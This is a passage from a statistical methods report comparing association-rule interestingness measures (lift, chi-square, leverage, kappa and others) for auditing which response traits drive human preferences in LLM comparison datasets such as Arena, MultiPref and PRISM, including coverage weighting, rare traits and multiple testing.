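Rules mined from supermarket data have many outcomes, such as bread, saffron or dairy products, each with its own base rate. In a preference audit every rule has the same outcome, so correcting for the base rate can't change how the traits rank. The bias that Hahsler and Hornik found in confidence also disappears. Confidence meets Piatetsky-Shapiro's first requirement here, because it is always 0.5 for a trait that has no effect.

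Kirchgessner and colleagues saw part of this effect in their own data. They ranked 1,651,024 rules about 64 products, one product at a time so that the outcome stayed the same. Their 34 measures produced only 25 different rankings. Confidence, lift, added value and three other measures gave the same ranking, and chi-square and the Gini index shared another. With the base rate fixed at one half and the votes coded as below, more of the differences between measures disappear.

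### Three groups of measures

| Measure | Value on preference data | Coverage exponent (ω) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | a | 0 |
| Lift | 2a | 0 |
| Added value | s/2 | 0 |
| Conviction | 1 / (1 − s) | 0 |
| Odds | a / (1 − a) | 0 |
| Odds ratio | (a / (1 − a))² | 0 |
| Correlation | √r × s | ½ |
| Chi-square (sign test) | N × r × s² | ½ |
| J-measure | About 0.36 × r × s² | About ½ |
| Leverage, weighted relative accuracy | r × s/4 | 1 |

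**Agreement alone (ω = 0).** Confidence, lift, added value, conviction and the two kinds of odds do not contain r. They all rise with agreement, so they rank traits in the same order, from most preferred to most rejected. Findeis and colleagues checked one such pair, agreement and unweighted kappa (another name for strength), and found that the two always ranked traits identically on their datasets.

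Kirchgessner and colleagues report a slightly weaker result. When they fixed the product, the ranking by odds (which they call "Sebag-Schoenauer") matched the ranking by lift 89% of the time. Algebraically, the two rankings should be identical, so the mismatches presumably come from ties or rounding.

Lift is also easier to interpret on preference data, because its maximum is 2 for every trait. Shaikh and colleagues point out that the maximum normally depends on how common the items are. If X appears in half the baskets, a lift of 1.95 is nearly the highest possible value, but if X appears in a tenth of them, the maximum could be 10.

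The measures in this group differ in how they treat traits that people dislike. On Arena, offensiveness and refusals have almost equal strengths in opposite directions, +0.74 and −0.75, but their convictions, 3.8 and 0.57, don't look like opposites. An auditor who wants to list traits by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, should use strength itself or the logarithm of the odds, because both change only in sign when "more offensive" becomes "less offensive".

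The odds ratio needs a second set of responses for comparison, and the obvious choice here is the rival responses, which show the trait less. Each win for a response with more of the trait is a loss for its rival, so the table of counts is symmetrical.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the trait more | W | L |
| Shows the trait less | L | W |

The odds are W/L in the top row and L/W in the bottom row, so the odds ratio is (W/L)². The two rows have equal totals, as do the two columns. Tan and colleagues found that many measures become consistent after "table standardization", which rescales a table until its totals match in this way. Preference data have matching totals without rescaling. If an auditor used only this table, even correlation and leverage would depend on agreement alone, because they would equal s and s/4. Coverage affects a score only when the calculation also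 includes the comparisons where the trait does not apply.

**Evidence against chance (ω = ½).** An auditor can correlate the trait vote with the annotator's choice over all comparisons. The vote is 1 if the first response shows the trait more, −1 if the second does and 0 if the trait does not apply. The choice is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. If the order of the responses is random, both averages are zero. The average product of vote and choice is r × s, and their standard deviations are √r and 1, so the correlation is r × s / √r, or √r × s. WIMHF's standardised coefficients involve the same division by √r.

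The sign test uses the same information to check whether wins and losses could plausibly come from coin tosses. Chance would split the W + L applicable comparisons evenly, and the chi-square for the actual split is

(W − L)² / (W + L) = N × r × s²

Chi-square equals N × r × s², where N is the sample size, r is the trait's coverage and s is its strength. It is about 408 for formatting on Arena and about 394 for refusals. Halving a trait's coverage halves its chi-square, but chi-square also squares strength. Its square root, √N × √r × s, is therefore fairer to compare with measures that don't square strength, and in it coverage has an exponent of 1/2. This square root is the correlation times a constant, so chi-square and correlation rank traits identically if the correlation's sign is ignored.

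The J-measure gives nearly the same ranking. With a base rate of one half, it is r/2 times the number of bits that the trait provides about the winner. That number ranges from 0 if agreement is 0.5 to 1 if the trait always wins or always loses. It is almost exactly proportional to s² for weak traits and grows slightly faster for strong ones. On the five Arena traits, the only change is that refusals, at 0.016 bits, move ahead of formatting, at 0.015 bits, into first place.

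The textbook correlation for shopping baskets has only two categories, X and "not X". On preference data, it would group responses that show less of the trait with responses in comparisons where the trait does not apply. The correlation is then s × √(r / (2 − r)), which gives more weight to very common traits. It ranks the five Arena traits in the same order as r × s, although verbosity, factual correctness and refusals almost tie. An auditor who reports a correlation should therefore say how they coded the trait votes.

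**Net wins (ω = 1).** Leverage and weighted relative accuracy both become r × s/4, so the Feedback Forensics score is four times the measure that Piatetsky-Shapiro proposed in 1991. Inverse Constitutional AI sorts its principles by W − L, which is leverage multiplied by 4N, so it gives the same ranking. The other formula that Kannan and Bhaskaran call leverage becomes a − r/4, which penalizes a trait for being common.

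Support (r × a/2) belongs to none of the three groups. It counts wins without subtracting losses, so a trait with no effect on anyone's choice can score higher than a rare trait that wins every time.

Kirchgessner and colleagues found much the same division empirically. They grouped 34 measures by how similarly the measures ranked the supermarket rules for a given product, and got six families. Confidence, lift, added value, conviction and the odds measures fell into one family, chi-square, correlation, the Gini index and the J-measure into a second, and leverage into a third. The top-ranked rules covered more of the product's sales in the second family than in the first, and more again in the third, as one would expect if each family gives coverage more weight than the one before. Supermarket products have base rates far below one half, so the division doesn't seem to depend on the symmetry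 of preference data.

### Klösgen's family

The three groups belong to a single formula from subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining that looks for parts of a population where some outcome is unusually common, such as a group of patients with a high rate of complications. Willi Klösgen, who worked on the subgroup discovery system Explora in the 1990s, scored a subgroup by

g^ω × (p − p₀)

where g is the share of the population in the subgroup, p is the rate of the outcome inside it and p₀ is the rate in the whole population. In a preference audit, g corresponds to coverage, p to agreement and p₀ to one half. The formula becomes r^ω × (a − ½), which is half of r^ω × s. The coverage exponent in this report is therefore Klösgen's.

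The score equals added value when ω = 0 and is proportional to weighted relative accuracy when ω = 1. When ω = ½, it is proportional to the statistic of a binomial test, which is roughly the number of standard errors between the trait's results and those expected from a coin toss. The score at ω = ½ therefore measures the strength of the evidence that a trait has any effect, which isn't quite the same as the trait's importance.

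Nothing restricts ω to these values, and Piatetsky-Shapiro's three requirements do not determine which value to use. In terms of wins and losses, r^ω × s is proportional to (W − L) / (W + L)^(1 − ω). For any ω between 0 and 2, this is zero when wins equal losses, rises if some losses turn into wins, and falls if losses are added while the number of wins stays the same. A formula that meets all three requirements can therefore rank offensiveness either second or last among the five traits, depending on ω.

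Of the five further properties, the one about multiplying a row or column by a constant bears on the exponent. Halving a trait's coverage without changing its agreement halves both rows of the symmetrical table, and the score stays the same only if ω = 0. But an auditor choosing ω is already deciding whether the score should stay the same, so the property does not help with that choice.

Preference data has no exact counterpart to adding baskets that contain neither X nor Y, because every decided comparison contains a preferred response. The closest equivalent is adding comparisons in which none of the traits applies. This reduces r × s by the same factor for every trait, so the ranking stays the same for any ω.

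Tables of measures usually give a formula for "Klosgen" that differs from the subgroup formula. Both Kirchgessner and colleagues and Kannan and Bhaskaran list one that starts with √P(XY), the square root of support, where the subgroup formula would have the square root of coverage. In its simplest version, which multiplies this root by added value, the score depends on how the auditor words the trait. On Arena, "refuses to answer" loses seven times out of eight, so "refuses less" wins seven times out of eight. The second wording's score would be √7, or about 2.6, times as large in absolute value as the first's. With the square root of coverage, the two scores differ only in sign.

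### Five traits, three rankings

The table below shows scores for the running examples from Arena at each of the three exponents. The scores omit the sign so refusals, which people dislike, can be compared with traits people like.

| The response that… | ω = 1 | ω = ½ | ω = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.170 (1st) | 0.202 (1st) | 0.24 (4th) |
| is more verbose | 0.154 (2nd) | 0.157 (4th) | 0.16 (5th) |
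| is more factually correct | 0.105 (3rd) | 0.192 (3rd) | 0.35 (3rd) |
| refuses to answer | 0.053 (4th) | 0.198 (2nd) | 0.75 (1st) |
| is more offensive | 0.005 (5th) | 0.062 (5th) | 0.74 (2nd) |

As coverage counts for less, refusals rise from fourth place to second and then first, while verbosity drops from second to fourth and then last. Factual correctness stays in the middle.

The exponent at which two traits tie comes from setting their scores equal:

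ω = ln(s₁/s₂) / ln(r₂/r₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the two strengths. Offensiveness has about three times the strength of structured formatting, but formatting has about 101 times the coverage. Since 101 to the power of 0.24 is about 3, the two traits tie when the exponent on coverage is about 0.24. At lower exponents, offensiveness ranks higher. Of the ten pairs that the five traits make, eight change order as the exponent falls from 1 to 0.

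| Below an ω of about | This trait | Moves ahead of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Factual correctness | Verbosity |
| 0.59 | Refusals | Verbosity |
| 0.52 | Refusals | Factual correctness |
| 0.49 | Refusals | Structured formatting |
| 0.44 | Factual correctness | Structured formatting |
| 0.31 | Offensiveness | Verbosity |
| 0.24 | Offensiveness | Structured formatting |
| 0.20 | Offensiveness | Factual correctness |

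The other two pairs keep the same order throughout this range. Refusals rank above offensiveness because they have more coverage and slightly greater strength, though the 0.01 gap in strength means little. Formatting has greater strength than verbosity and only slightly less coverage, so verbosity would need an exponent above 1.33 to rank above it.

Five of the eight changes happen between 0.44 and 0.67, so a compromise exponent of one half lies where the order of these traits is most sensitive to small changes. Because of rounding, the published 7% coverage of refusals could be anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, and the strengths have only two decimal places. Refusals could therefore overtake formatting anywhere between about 0.47 and 0.52, and the published figures don't settle which of the two ranks higher at exactly one half.

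The contrast is even sharper across all 40 traits that Findeis and colleagues measured. With ω = 1, the five highest-scoring traits on Arena are structured formatting, verbosity, factual correctness, giving examples and sounding confident. With ω = 0, they are refusals, offensiveness, inappropriate language, an avoidant tone and suggesting illegal activities. The two lists share no traits. With ω = ½, an avoidant tone comes first because it has a strength of −0.66 and applies to 11% of comparisons. Structured formatting, refusals, factual correctness and verbosity follow.

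The choice of measure matters for the five Arena traits because their coverage runs from 0.7% to 96%, a factor of about 137, and a range that wide affects the scores at any exponent above zero. Older studies found that the choice often makes little difference. *Interestingness Measures for Association Patterns* (Tan and Kumar, 2000) found that leverage, confidence and several other measures behaved much like correlation at typical levels of support. The later paper by Tan and colleagues adds that removing rules with low support also makes many measures agree. Applying the 10% cut-off from Inverse Constitutional AI to the Arena traits would remove refusals and offensiveness, narrow the range of coverage to a factor of about three, and leave only two of the eight changes of order.

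## How does each measure go wrong?

Data miners have found that almost every measure they use fails in its own way. They found most of these failures in shopping data, where some products are thousands of times as common as others. A few don't occur in pairwise preference data, because the base rate is one half, but most still do in some form.

### Minimum support and the rare-item problem

The earliest failure happens before any scoring. Liu, Hsu and Ma, in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* (1999), give the example of a supermarket where few customers buy food processors, but each sale brings in more profit than a loaf of bread. Suppose 0.5% of receipts include both a food processor and a cooking pan, and 60% of people who buy the processor also buy the pan. To find this rule, the shop has to set its minimum support at 0.5% or lower. At that level it will also find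 rules such as "if bread, cheese and milk, then beer", which are useless because people buy all four products so often. Having to choose between missing rules about rare items and finding them among many meaningless ones is called the **rare-item problem**.

Liu, Hsu and Ma's remedy is to give each item its own minimum support and require a rule to meet the lowest minimum among its items. If the minimum is 2% for bread, 0.2% for clothes and 0.1% for shoes, a rule with 0.15% support passes if it links clothes to shoes but fails if it links clothes to bread. The minimums can be set by hand or calculated as a fixed fraction of each item's frequency, with a floor for very rare items. Liu, Hsu and Ma tried the calculated minimums on a confidential dataset of 700 transactions, in which some items appeared 500 times and others 30. With a fraction of one quarter, they found 8.5% as many frequent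 combinations of items as with a single minimum of 1%. They report that the user was happy with the result, but they didn't measure how many useful combinations the method had discarded.

The rare-item problem affects any audit with a cut-off, such as the 10% minimum coverage in Inverse Constitutional AI. One of the main reasons for a cut-off is to avoid checking every combination of items. A shop with 1,000 products, for example, has about 166 million possible combinations of three. That reason does not apply to audits, which usually score between 40 and a few hundred traits, one at a time.

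The other reason is that figures based on few comparisons are noisy. But the noise depends on the number of comparisons, not their share of the dataset. Offensiveness separates 0.7% of Arena pairs, which is 70 comparisons out of 10,000 but would be about 700 out of 100,000. A 10% cut-off discards the trait in both cases. An auditor who needs a minimum should therefore state it as a number of comparisons.

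Calculated minimums do not help with single traits. The rule "if a response shows the trait more, it is preferred" has a support of r × a/2, and the trait itself appears in r/2 of responses. If the minimum is a quarter of the trait's frequency, the rule passes when

r × a/2 ≥ ¼ × r/2, or a ≥ ¼

Coverage cancels out, so the minimum tests only agreement, apart from the floor. Refusals on Arena would fail because they win only one time in eight. Minimums set by hand are more useful. For example, an auditor could require more comparisons for a formatting trait than for a safety trait, because they would want to know about the safety trait even if it were rare.

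A minimum on support is also more likely to discard disliked traits than a minimum on coverage, because support counts only wins. On Arena, "refuses to answer" has a support of about 0.4% (88 wins among 20,000 responses), while "refuses less" has about 3.1%. A minimum support of 1% would discard the first wording and keep the second, although both describe the same comparisons.

### Confidence and common outcomes

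Confidence is higher for rules whose outcome is common anyway, as the bread and saffron example showed. Hahsler and Hornik found that this effect dominated the confidence scores in real grocery data.

In preference data, the effect disappears when every comparison has a winner, but it can return if an auditor includes ties. Suppose that annotators declare a tie in 20% of the comparisons where one trait applies and in 40% of those where another applies. If neither trait affected preferences, the first would win 40% of its comparisons and the second 30%. If both win 35%, they have the same confidence, even though people dislike the first trait and like the second.

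Findeis and colleagues leave out ties when they calculate agreement. This restores the base rate of one half but discards information about how often the trait decides a comparison. A trait with 10 wins, no losses and 990 ties would have an agreement of 1, even though it decided only 1% of the comparisons.

### Lift and the cut-off

Hahsler and Hornik examined lift in a month of receipts from a grocery shop, with 9,835 transactions and 169 product categories, and compared them with a simulated dataset of similar size in which all items were independent. The highest lifts came from pairs of very rare items that happened to appear in the same basket once.

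If two unrelated products each appear in 1% of 10,000 receipts, they would appear together in one receipt on average. There is a 26% probability that they appear together at least twice by chance, which gives a lift of 2 or more.

The usual defence is to set a minimum support, but this doesn't remove the problem. With a minimum of 0.1%, 50 rules in the simulated data still had a lift above 2. In both datasets, the rules with the highest lifts had support just above the minimum, so even a small change in the minimum would change which rules ranked first.

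On preference data, lift equals 2a and cannot exceed 2, so dividing by a tiny base rate no longer makes it extreme. But its ranking of traits still depends on the minimum cut-off. The table below shows which of the 40 Feedback Forensics traits would have the highest lift on Arena at different cut-offs.

| Minimum coverage | Trait with the highest lift | Its coverage | Its lift |
|---|---|---|---|
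| None | More offensive | 0.7% | 1.74 |
| 2% | More humour | 5% | 1.38 |
| 6% | More factually correct | 30% | 1.35 |
| 35% | More structured formatting, more examples (tied) | 71%, 42% | 1.24 |

The same thing happens when traits are ranked by strength in either direction. With a 10% cut-off, the top trait is an avoidant tone, which has a coverage of 11% and a strength of −0.66. A 12% cut-off would remove it and put factual correctness first, with a strength about half as large. These changes are not just noise, since 61 wins out of 70 for offensiveness is very unlikely to be luck. But an auditor who publishes the top of such a list should state the cut-off and which trait would have come first without it.

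### Hyper-lift and hyper-confidence

Hahsler and Hornik proposed two replacements that take chance into account. Lift divides the number of times two items occur together by the number expected if they were unrelated. **Hyper-lift** divides the same count by a higher number, which chance would exceed at most 1% of the time. **Hyper-confidence** is the probability that, by chance, the items would occur together less often than they do in the data. It equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts.

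Hyper-lift is easy to adapt to preference data by using coin tosses as the model of chance. In 70 tosses, the 99th percentile is 45 heads, so offensiveness has a hyper-lift of 61/45, or 1.36. The next table compares offensiveness with other Arena traits and an invented trait that wins three times out of three. The counts for humour and factual correctness are approximate.

| Trait | Wins | Lift | Hyper-lift |
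|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trait | 3 of 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| More offensive | 61 of 70 | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| More humour | 345 of 500 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| More factually correct | 2,025 of 3,000 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| More structured formatting | 4,390 of 7,082 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

The invented trait falls from first place to last, while offensiveness still ranks above formatting. This seems better than the result of ranking by lift or using a strict cut-off.

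Hyper-confidence can filter out traits that may have no effect, but it cannot rank the remaining traits meaningfully. The chance of getting at least 61 heads in 70 tosses is about one in 16 billion, so the hyper-confidence of offensiveness rounds to 1 even at nine decimal places. The values for formatting, verbosity and factual correctness also round to 1.

The evidence that hyper-lift and hyper-confidence beat lift is mixed. For pairs of items in the simulated grocery data, 3,718 rules had a lift above 1, but only 100 had a hyper-lift above 1. That comparison makes hyper-lift look better than it is, because a lift above 1 is a very lenient threshold. When Hahsler and Hornik included longer rules, requiring a lift above 2 kept 27,334 rules from the real grocery data and 180 from the simulated data. Requiring a hyper-lift above 1 kept 30,083 and 196, which is nearly the same ratio. Hyper-confidence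 did clearly better than lift on 100 artificial datasets with known patterns, but chi-square was only slightly worse than hyper-confidence. An auditor who already runs a significance test probably wouldn't gain much by adding hyper-confidence.

### Infinite scores for traits that never lose

Conviction and odds both divide by the number of losses, so they rise steeply as losses approach zero and become infinite when a trait never loses. The table shows this for a trait that applies to 70 comparisons.

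| Wins and losses | Strength | Odds | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 and 2 | 0.94 | 34 | 17.5 |
| 69 and 1 | 0.97 | 69 | 35 |
| 70 and 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

A single vote can change a trait's conviction from 35 to infinity, and single votes are not very reliable. In the human check of Feedback Forensics, the judge and the developers picked different responses about one time in eight. Infinite scores also tie, so a trait with three wins and no losses ranks the same as one with 300 wins and no losses.

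A trait with no effect can have a high win rate by chance, even when the base rate is one half. This is most likely for rare traits, because a trait with no effect that applies to only three comparisons has a one in eight chance of winning all of them.

The problem also affects tools that use logistic regression, because their coefficients are based on the logarithm of the odds. If a trait never loses, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite best coefficient for it, and the software returns a large number that depends on when it stopped searching. If the software applies a penalty to keep coefficients small, the number depends on the penalty.

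Shaikh and colleagues point out that Yule's Q is defined in cases where the odds ratio is not. On preference data it equals 2s / (1 + s²), where s is strength, and can't exceed 1. Strength can't exceed 1 either, and it is simpler. Neither measure distinguishes three wins out of three from 300 out of 300, so an auditor still has to look at the counts.

### Chi-square and the size of the dataset

Guillaume and colleagues call a measure "descriptive" if multiplying every count by the same number leaves it unchanged, and "statistical" otherwise. Strength and coverage-weighted strength are descriptive, while chi-square is statistical because doubling all the counts doubles it.

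Politeness on Arena has a coverage of 42% and a strength of about 0.01, which means the more polite response wins about 50.5% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons this gives a chi-square of 10,000 × 0.42 × 0.01², or 0.42, far below the usual 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the same figures held in all 100,000 comparisons of the public release, chi-square would be 4.2 and politeness would pass, even though people's preference for it would be no stronger. Correcting for the number of traits tested raises the threshold, but chi-square will still exceed it if the dataset is large enough.

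Chi-square scales with the size of the dataset, N. This doesn't affect the ranking within one dataset, because every trait's score is multiplied by the same N. It matters when an auditor compares datasets or counts how many traits are significant in each, because the larger dataset will tend to have more significant traits even if its annotators have weaker preferences. Dividing chi-square by N, or using the correlation instead, removes the dependence on size.

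Guillaume and colleagues also identify measures that give nearly the same score to all positive associations once the dataset is large enough. Hyper-confidence does this on Arena.

### Leverage and reliable rare traits

Leverage has the opposite bias to lift. Suppose 10 of a shop's 1,000 receipts include saffron, all 10 include rice, and 300 receipts include rice overall. The leverage of "if saffron, then rice" is 0.01 − 0.003, or 0.007. "If butter, then bread" from the previous section scores 0.03, over four times as much, although buying butter raises the chance of bread only from 60% to 75%.

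On preference data, a trait's coverage-weighted strength can never exceed its coverage. Formatting scores 0.17 on Arena, so a trait would need a coverage of at least 17% to match it, even if annotators preferred the trait every time. Nineteen of the 40 traits have less coverage than that, so none of them could have come first on Arena. They include refusals, humour, agreeing with the user and all the traits about offensive or illegal content.

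The limit can also hide differences between datasets. Findeis and colleagues compared Arena, MultiPref and PRISM on all 40 traits. Measured by strength, the largest differences were for inappropriate language and offensiveness, which Arena's visitors liked and MultiPref's annotators disliked. Measured by coverage-weighted strength, offensiveness scored 0.01 in Arena and −0.01 in MultiPref and ranked only 35th by size of difference, so a reader of that ranking would probably miss that the two groups had opposite preferences.

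Findeis and colleagues object to dropping the coverage weight because offensiveness then becomes the most encouraged trait on Arena, ahead of formatting, which applies to about 100 times as many comparisons. They think widely relevant traits are more informative to many users, so they made the weighted score the default. This is reasonable for a summary of a whole dataset, but it is a judgement about what users want to know, and a near-zero score for a strong but rare trait is still just as misleading.

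### Comparisons where the trait does not apply

A measure is **null-invariant** if adding baskets with neither X nor Y leaves it unchanged. Suppose we add 1,000 receipts from people who bought only newspapers to the 1,000 in the butter and bread example. Lift doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, and leverage rises from 0.03 to 0.045. The relationship between butter and bread hasn't changed, but both products now appear in a smaller share of receipts, so we would expect fewer joint purchases by chance. Confidence stays at 0.75 because it only uses receipts with butter. Cosine also ignores receipts with neither item, so it stays at 0.43.

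For a single trait, the closest equivalent in preference data is to add comparisons where that trait does not apply. If we add 10,000 such comparisons to the Arena sample, the formatting figures change as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chi-square | 408 | 408 |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Coverage-weighted strength | 0.17 | 0.085 |

Doubling the number of comparisons by adding ones where the trait doesn't apply leaves strength unchanged and halves coverage-weighted strength. Lift also stays the same because here it depends only on agreement, whereas in the shop example it was sensitive to extra baskets. Chi-square stays the same because N doubles while coverage halves. It grows only when the added comparisons include some where the trait applies.

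If none of the other traits apply to the new comparisons either, the ranking stays the same. But new prompts usually involve some traits and not others. Suppose the same annotators judge two kinds of prompt, technical and sensitive. Formatting separates 80% of the technical pairs and 20% of the sensitive ones, with a strength of 0.25 in both. Refusals separate none of the technical pairs and 30% of the sensitive ones, with a strength of −0.75.

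In a dataset with 80% technical prompts, the coverage-weighted strength is 0.17 for formatting and −0.045 for refusals. With 80% sensitive prompts, it is 0.08 for formatting and −0.18 for refusals. Formatting seems more important in the first dataset and refusals in the second, although the annotators and their preferences are the same.

The published results contain similar cases.

| Trait | Dataset | Coverage | Strength | Coverage-weighted strength |
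|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | Arena | 71% | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| | PRISM | 20% | +0.46 | +0.09 |
| Factual correctness | Arena | 30% | +0.35 | +0.11 |
| | MultiPref | 14% | +0.51 | +0.07 |
| Refusals | Arena | 7% | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| | PRISM | 16% | −0.33 | −0.05 |

By coverage-weighted strength, Arena's visitors care more about formatting than PRISM's annotators do and more about factual correctness than MultiPref's do, but by strength alone they care less in both cases. The two coverage-weighted scores for refusals match, although Arena's visitors reject refusals far more consistently. Auditors comparing groups of people should therefore start with strength and report coverage separately.

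Null-invariance doesn't make strength fully comparable across sets of prompts, because it only means that adding comparisons where the trait doesn't apply leaves the score unchanged. New prompts can also add comparisons where the trait applies but people feel differently about it, as with a request for an insulting limerick. Findeis and colleagues warn that the same annotators may encourage different traits in different contexts.

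Strength can also fall when a judge becomes more lenient about whether a trait applies, even if coverage-weighted strength (r × s) stays the same. Suppose a trait has 61 wins and 9 losses, and the judge then starts to count tiny differences, which adds 500 wins and 500 losses. Strength falls from 0.74 to about 0.05, but r × s doesn't change because wins minus losses is still 52. Coverage-weighted strength is therefore safer when judges differ in how readily they say that a trait applies, while strength is safer when the prompts differ.

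### Kappa when chance agreement comes from the data

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes that can arise when the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is estimated from the labels themselves.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose two people label 100 comparisons by whether a trait applies, and agree on 90 of them. If they each answer "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If they each answer "yes" only 10% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.82, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually match. Kappa then falls to 0.44.

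The other paradox is that labellers can get a higher kappa when they answer "yes" at different rates. If two people each answer "yes" 75% of the time and agree on 70% of comparisons, kappa is 0.20. If one answers "yes" 70% of the time and the other 40%, with the same 70% agreement, kappa is 0.44. Kappa is higher in the second case because the two would agree less often by chance.

The human check of Feedback Forensics contains a clear case of the first paradox. The two developers agreed 90% of the time on whether each of two traits applied, but kappa was 0.61 for one (factual correctness) and 0.25 for the other (ending with a follow-up question). For four of the ten traits, the developers always agreed on which response showed the trait more, but kappa was undefined because each of them had used only one label.

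This also affects the earlier comparison of average kappas, which were 0.34 for whether a trait applies and 0.60 for which response shows it more. Part of that gap may arise because people use the labels "applies" and "does not apply" unevenly. The raw agreement rates, 82% and 88%, are much closer.

In 1993, Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two labels. It equals 2a − 1, the same formula as strength. Random order justifies the value of one half when labellers choose between two responses, but nothing similar justifies it when they judge whether a trait applies, since two careful labellers may both answer "no" most of the time.

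### The MultiPref case

The estimate of chance agreement can change an audit's results substantially. In MultiPref, 77% of the preference labels pick the response stored second. When Findeis and colleagues estimated chance agreement from the data, the coverage-weighted strength of "is more concise" shrank from −0.29 to −0.06.

We can work backwards to see roughly what happened. The trait has a coverage of 66% and an agreement of about 0.28, so a score of −0.06 implies a chance agreement of about 0.34. That fits if the judge found the second response more concise in only about 20% of the pairs where the trait applied:

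0.77 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.80 ≈ 0.34

An observed agreement of 0.28 is far below 0.5 but only a little below 0.34. Under this estimate, most of the dislike of concise answers therefore counts as a coincidence of position. But the judge received the responses in random order, so it could not have favoured the one stored second, and its votes were uneven because the responses differed.

The average shift across the 40 traits was 0.044, compared with 0.233 for the largest, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. On Arena and PRISM, which store their pairs in random order, estimated chance agreement was within 0.013 of 0.5 for every trait, so the choice of method made almost no difference.

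The most extreme result came from comparisons between models. The toolkit always stored the target model's response in the same position, which made estimated chance agreement equal to observed agreement. Kappa was therefore zero or undefined for all 400 combinations of model and trait, however much the models differed.

The smaller MultiPref score still has some meaning if the stored order reflects something real, such as which model wrote each response. In that case, it roughly measures what conciseness adds to a prediction that already uses position. An auditor who wants to know that should control for the model explicitly instead of relying on column order. For an ordinary audit, the simplest protection is to shuffle the two responses in each pair before calculating anything, or to fix chance agreement at one half.

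### The failures side by side

| Measure | Failure | Consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum support or coverage | Discards rare items before scoring | Rare traits disappear however strong they are; set the minimum as a number of comparisons |
| Confidence | Rewards outcomes that are common anyway | No problem if every comparison has a winner; returns if ties count |
| Lift | Puts rules just above the cut-off on top | Cannot exceed 2, but the top trait still changes with the cut-off |
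| Hyper-confidence | Approaches 1 for every real effect in a large dataset | Can filter traits but not rank them |
| Conviction, odds | Infinite when a trait never loses | One vote can change the score completely; use strength and show the counts |
| Chi-square | Grows with the size of the dataset | Tiny effects become significant; do not compare scores across datasets of different sizes |
| Leverage, coverage-weighted strength | Cannot exceed coverage | Strong rare traits score close to zero, and opposite preferences can look alike |
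| Correlation, coverage-weighted strength | Fall when comparisons without the trait are added | A different mix of prompts changes the scores even if preferences stay the same |
| Strength | Falls when the judge counts differences that do not matter | Scores from judges with different standards are hard to compare |
| Kappa with estimated chance | Depends on how often each label or position occurs | The stored order of responses can hide a preference; shuffle pairs or fix chance at one half |

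## How far can the figures for a rare trait be trusted?

The strength of offensiveness on Arena, +0.74, comes from 70 comparisons that a language model picked out. A new batch of votes or a different judge would give a somewhat different figure. Both sources of error affect rare traits most, and scores that give coverage little weight put rare traits at the top of the ranking.

### Sampling error

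If a trait applies to n comparisons and has strength s, the standard error of its strength is about √((1 − s²) / n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For coverage-weighted strength, the standard error is √((r − (r × s)²) / N), where r is coverage and N is the size of the dataset. The table shows the results of both formulas for the five Arena traits.

| The response that… | Comparisons | Strength, 95% interval | Coverage-weighted strength |
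|---|---|---|---|
| is more offensive | 70 | 0.59 to 0.90 | 0.005 ± 0.002 |
| refuses to answer | 700 | −0.80 to −0.70 | −0.053 ± 0.005 |
| is more factually correct | 3,000 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.105 ± 0.011 |
| has more structured formatting | 7,082 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.170 ± 0.016 |
| is more verbose | 9,600 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.154 ± 0.019 |

The margin of error for offensiveness is about seven times as wide as the one for formatting, but the two intervals are far apart. If sampling error is the only concern, there is little doubt that offensiveness has the greater strength, though the size of the gap is very uncertain.

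The last column can give a false sense of precision. The margin of 0.002 for offensiveness is almost a third of its score, while the margin for formatting is about a tenth of its score. Findeis and colleagues estimate their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw 10,000 new samples from the observed votes and measure how much the score varies between them. Their interval for formatting, 0.16 to 0.19, is close to the one in the table.

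The standard error formula for strength becomes unreliable when n is small. For a trait that wins three times out of three, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from −0.12 to 1 in that case, so the trait might have no effect. For offensiveness, the Wilson interval runs from 0.55 to 0.86.

All these intervals assume that the comparisons are independent. If one visitor cast 20 of the 70 votes while testing how rude the models could be, the true margin would be wider. All 100,000 comparisons in the public release should contain about 700 that differ in offensiveness, but ten times as many comparisons would narrow the margin only from ±0.16 to ±0.05.

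### Testing many traits at once

An audit also tests many traits, so some will look important by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a trait with no effect appears significant one time in 20. If none of the 40 Feedback Forensics traits had any effect, an auditor should still expect two to appear significant.

Data miners face a much larger version of this problem because they search millions of possible rules. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) give an extreme example in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*. A search of Covtype, a standard benchmark dataset, with minimum thresholds for support and confidence returned over 197 million top rules whose conditions made the outcome less likely. Statistically sound pattern discovery uses significance tests to exclude such rules.

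The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. With 40 traits, each needs a p-value below 0.00125. A trait with 70 comparisons must then win at least 49 of them, for a strength of 0.40, while a trait with 7,082 comparisons passes with a strength of 0.04. Offensiveness passes easily with 61 wins.

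Findeis and colleagues use this correction, but they test each trait only in the direction of its observed effect. A trait with no effect can therefore pass in either direction, and the chance of at least one false positive could be close to 10%. They also chose their 40 traits partly because those traits had performed well in earlier experiments with the toolkit. If those experiments used the same comparisons, dividing by 40 is too lenient, because the correction should count every trait tried.

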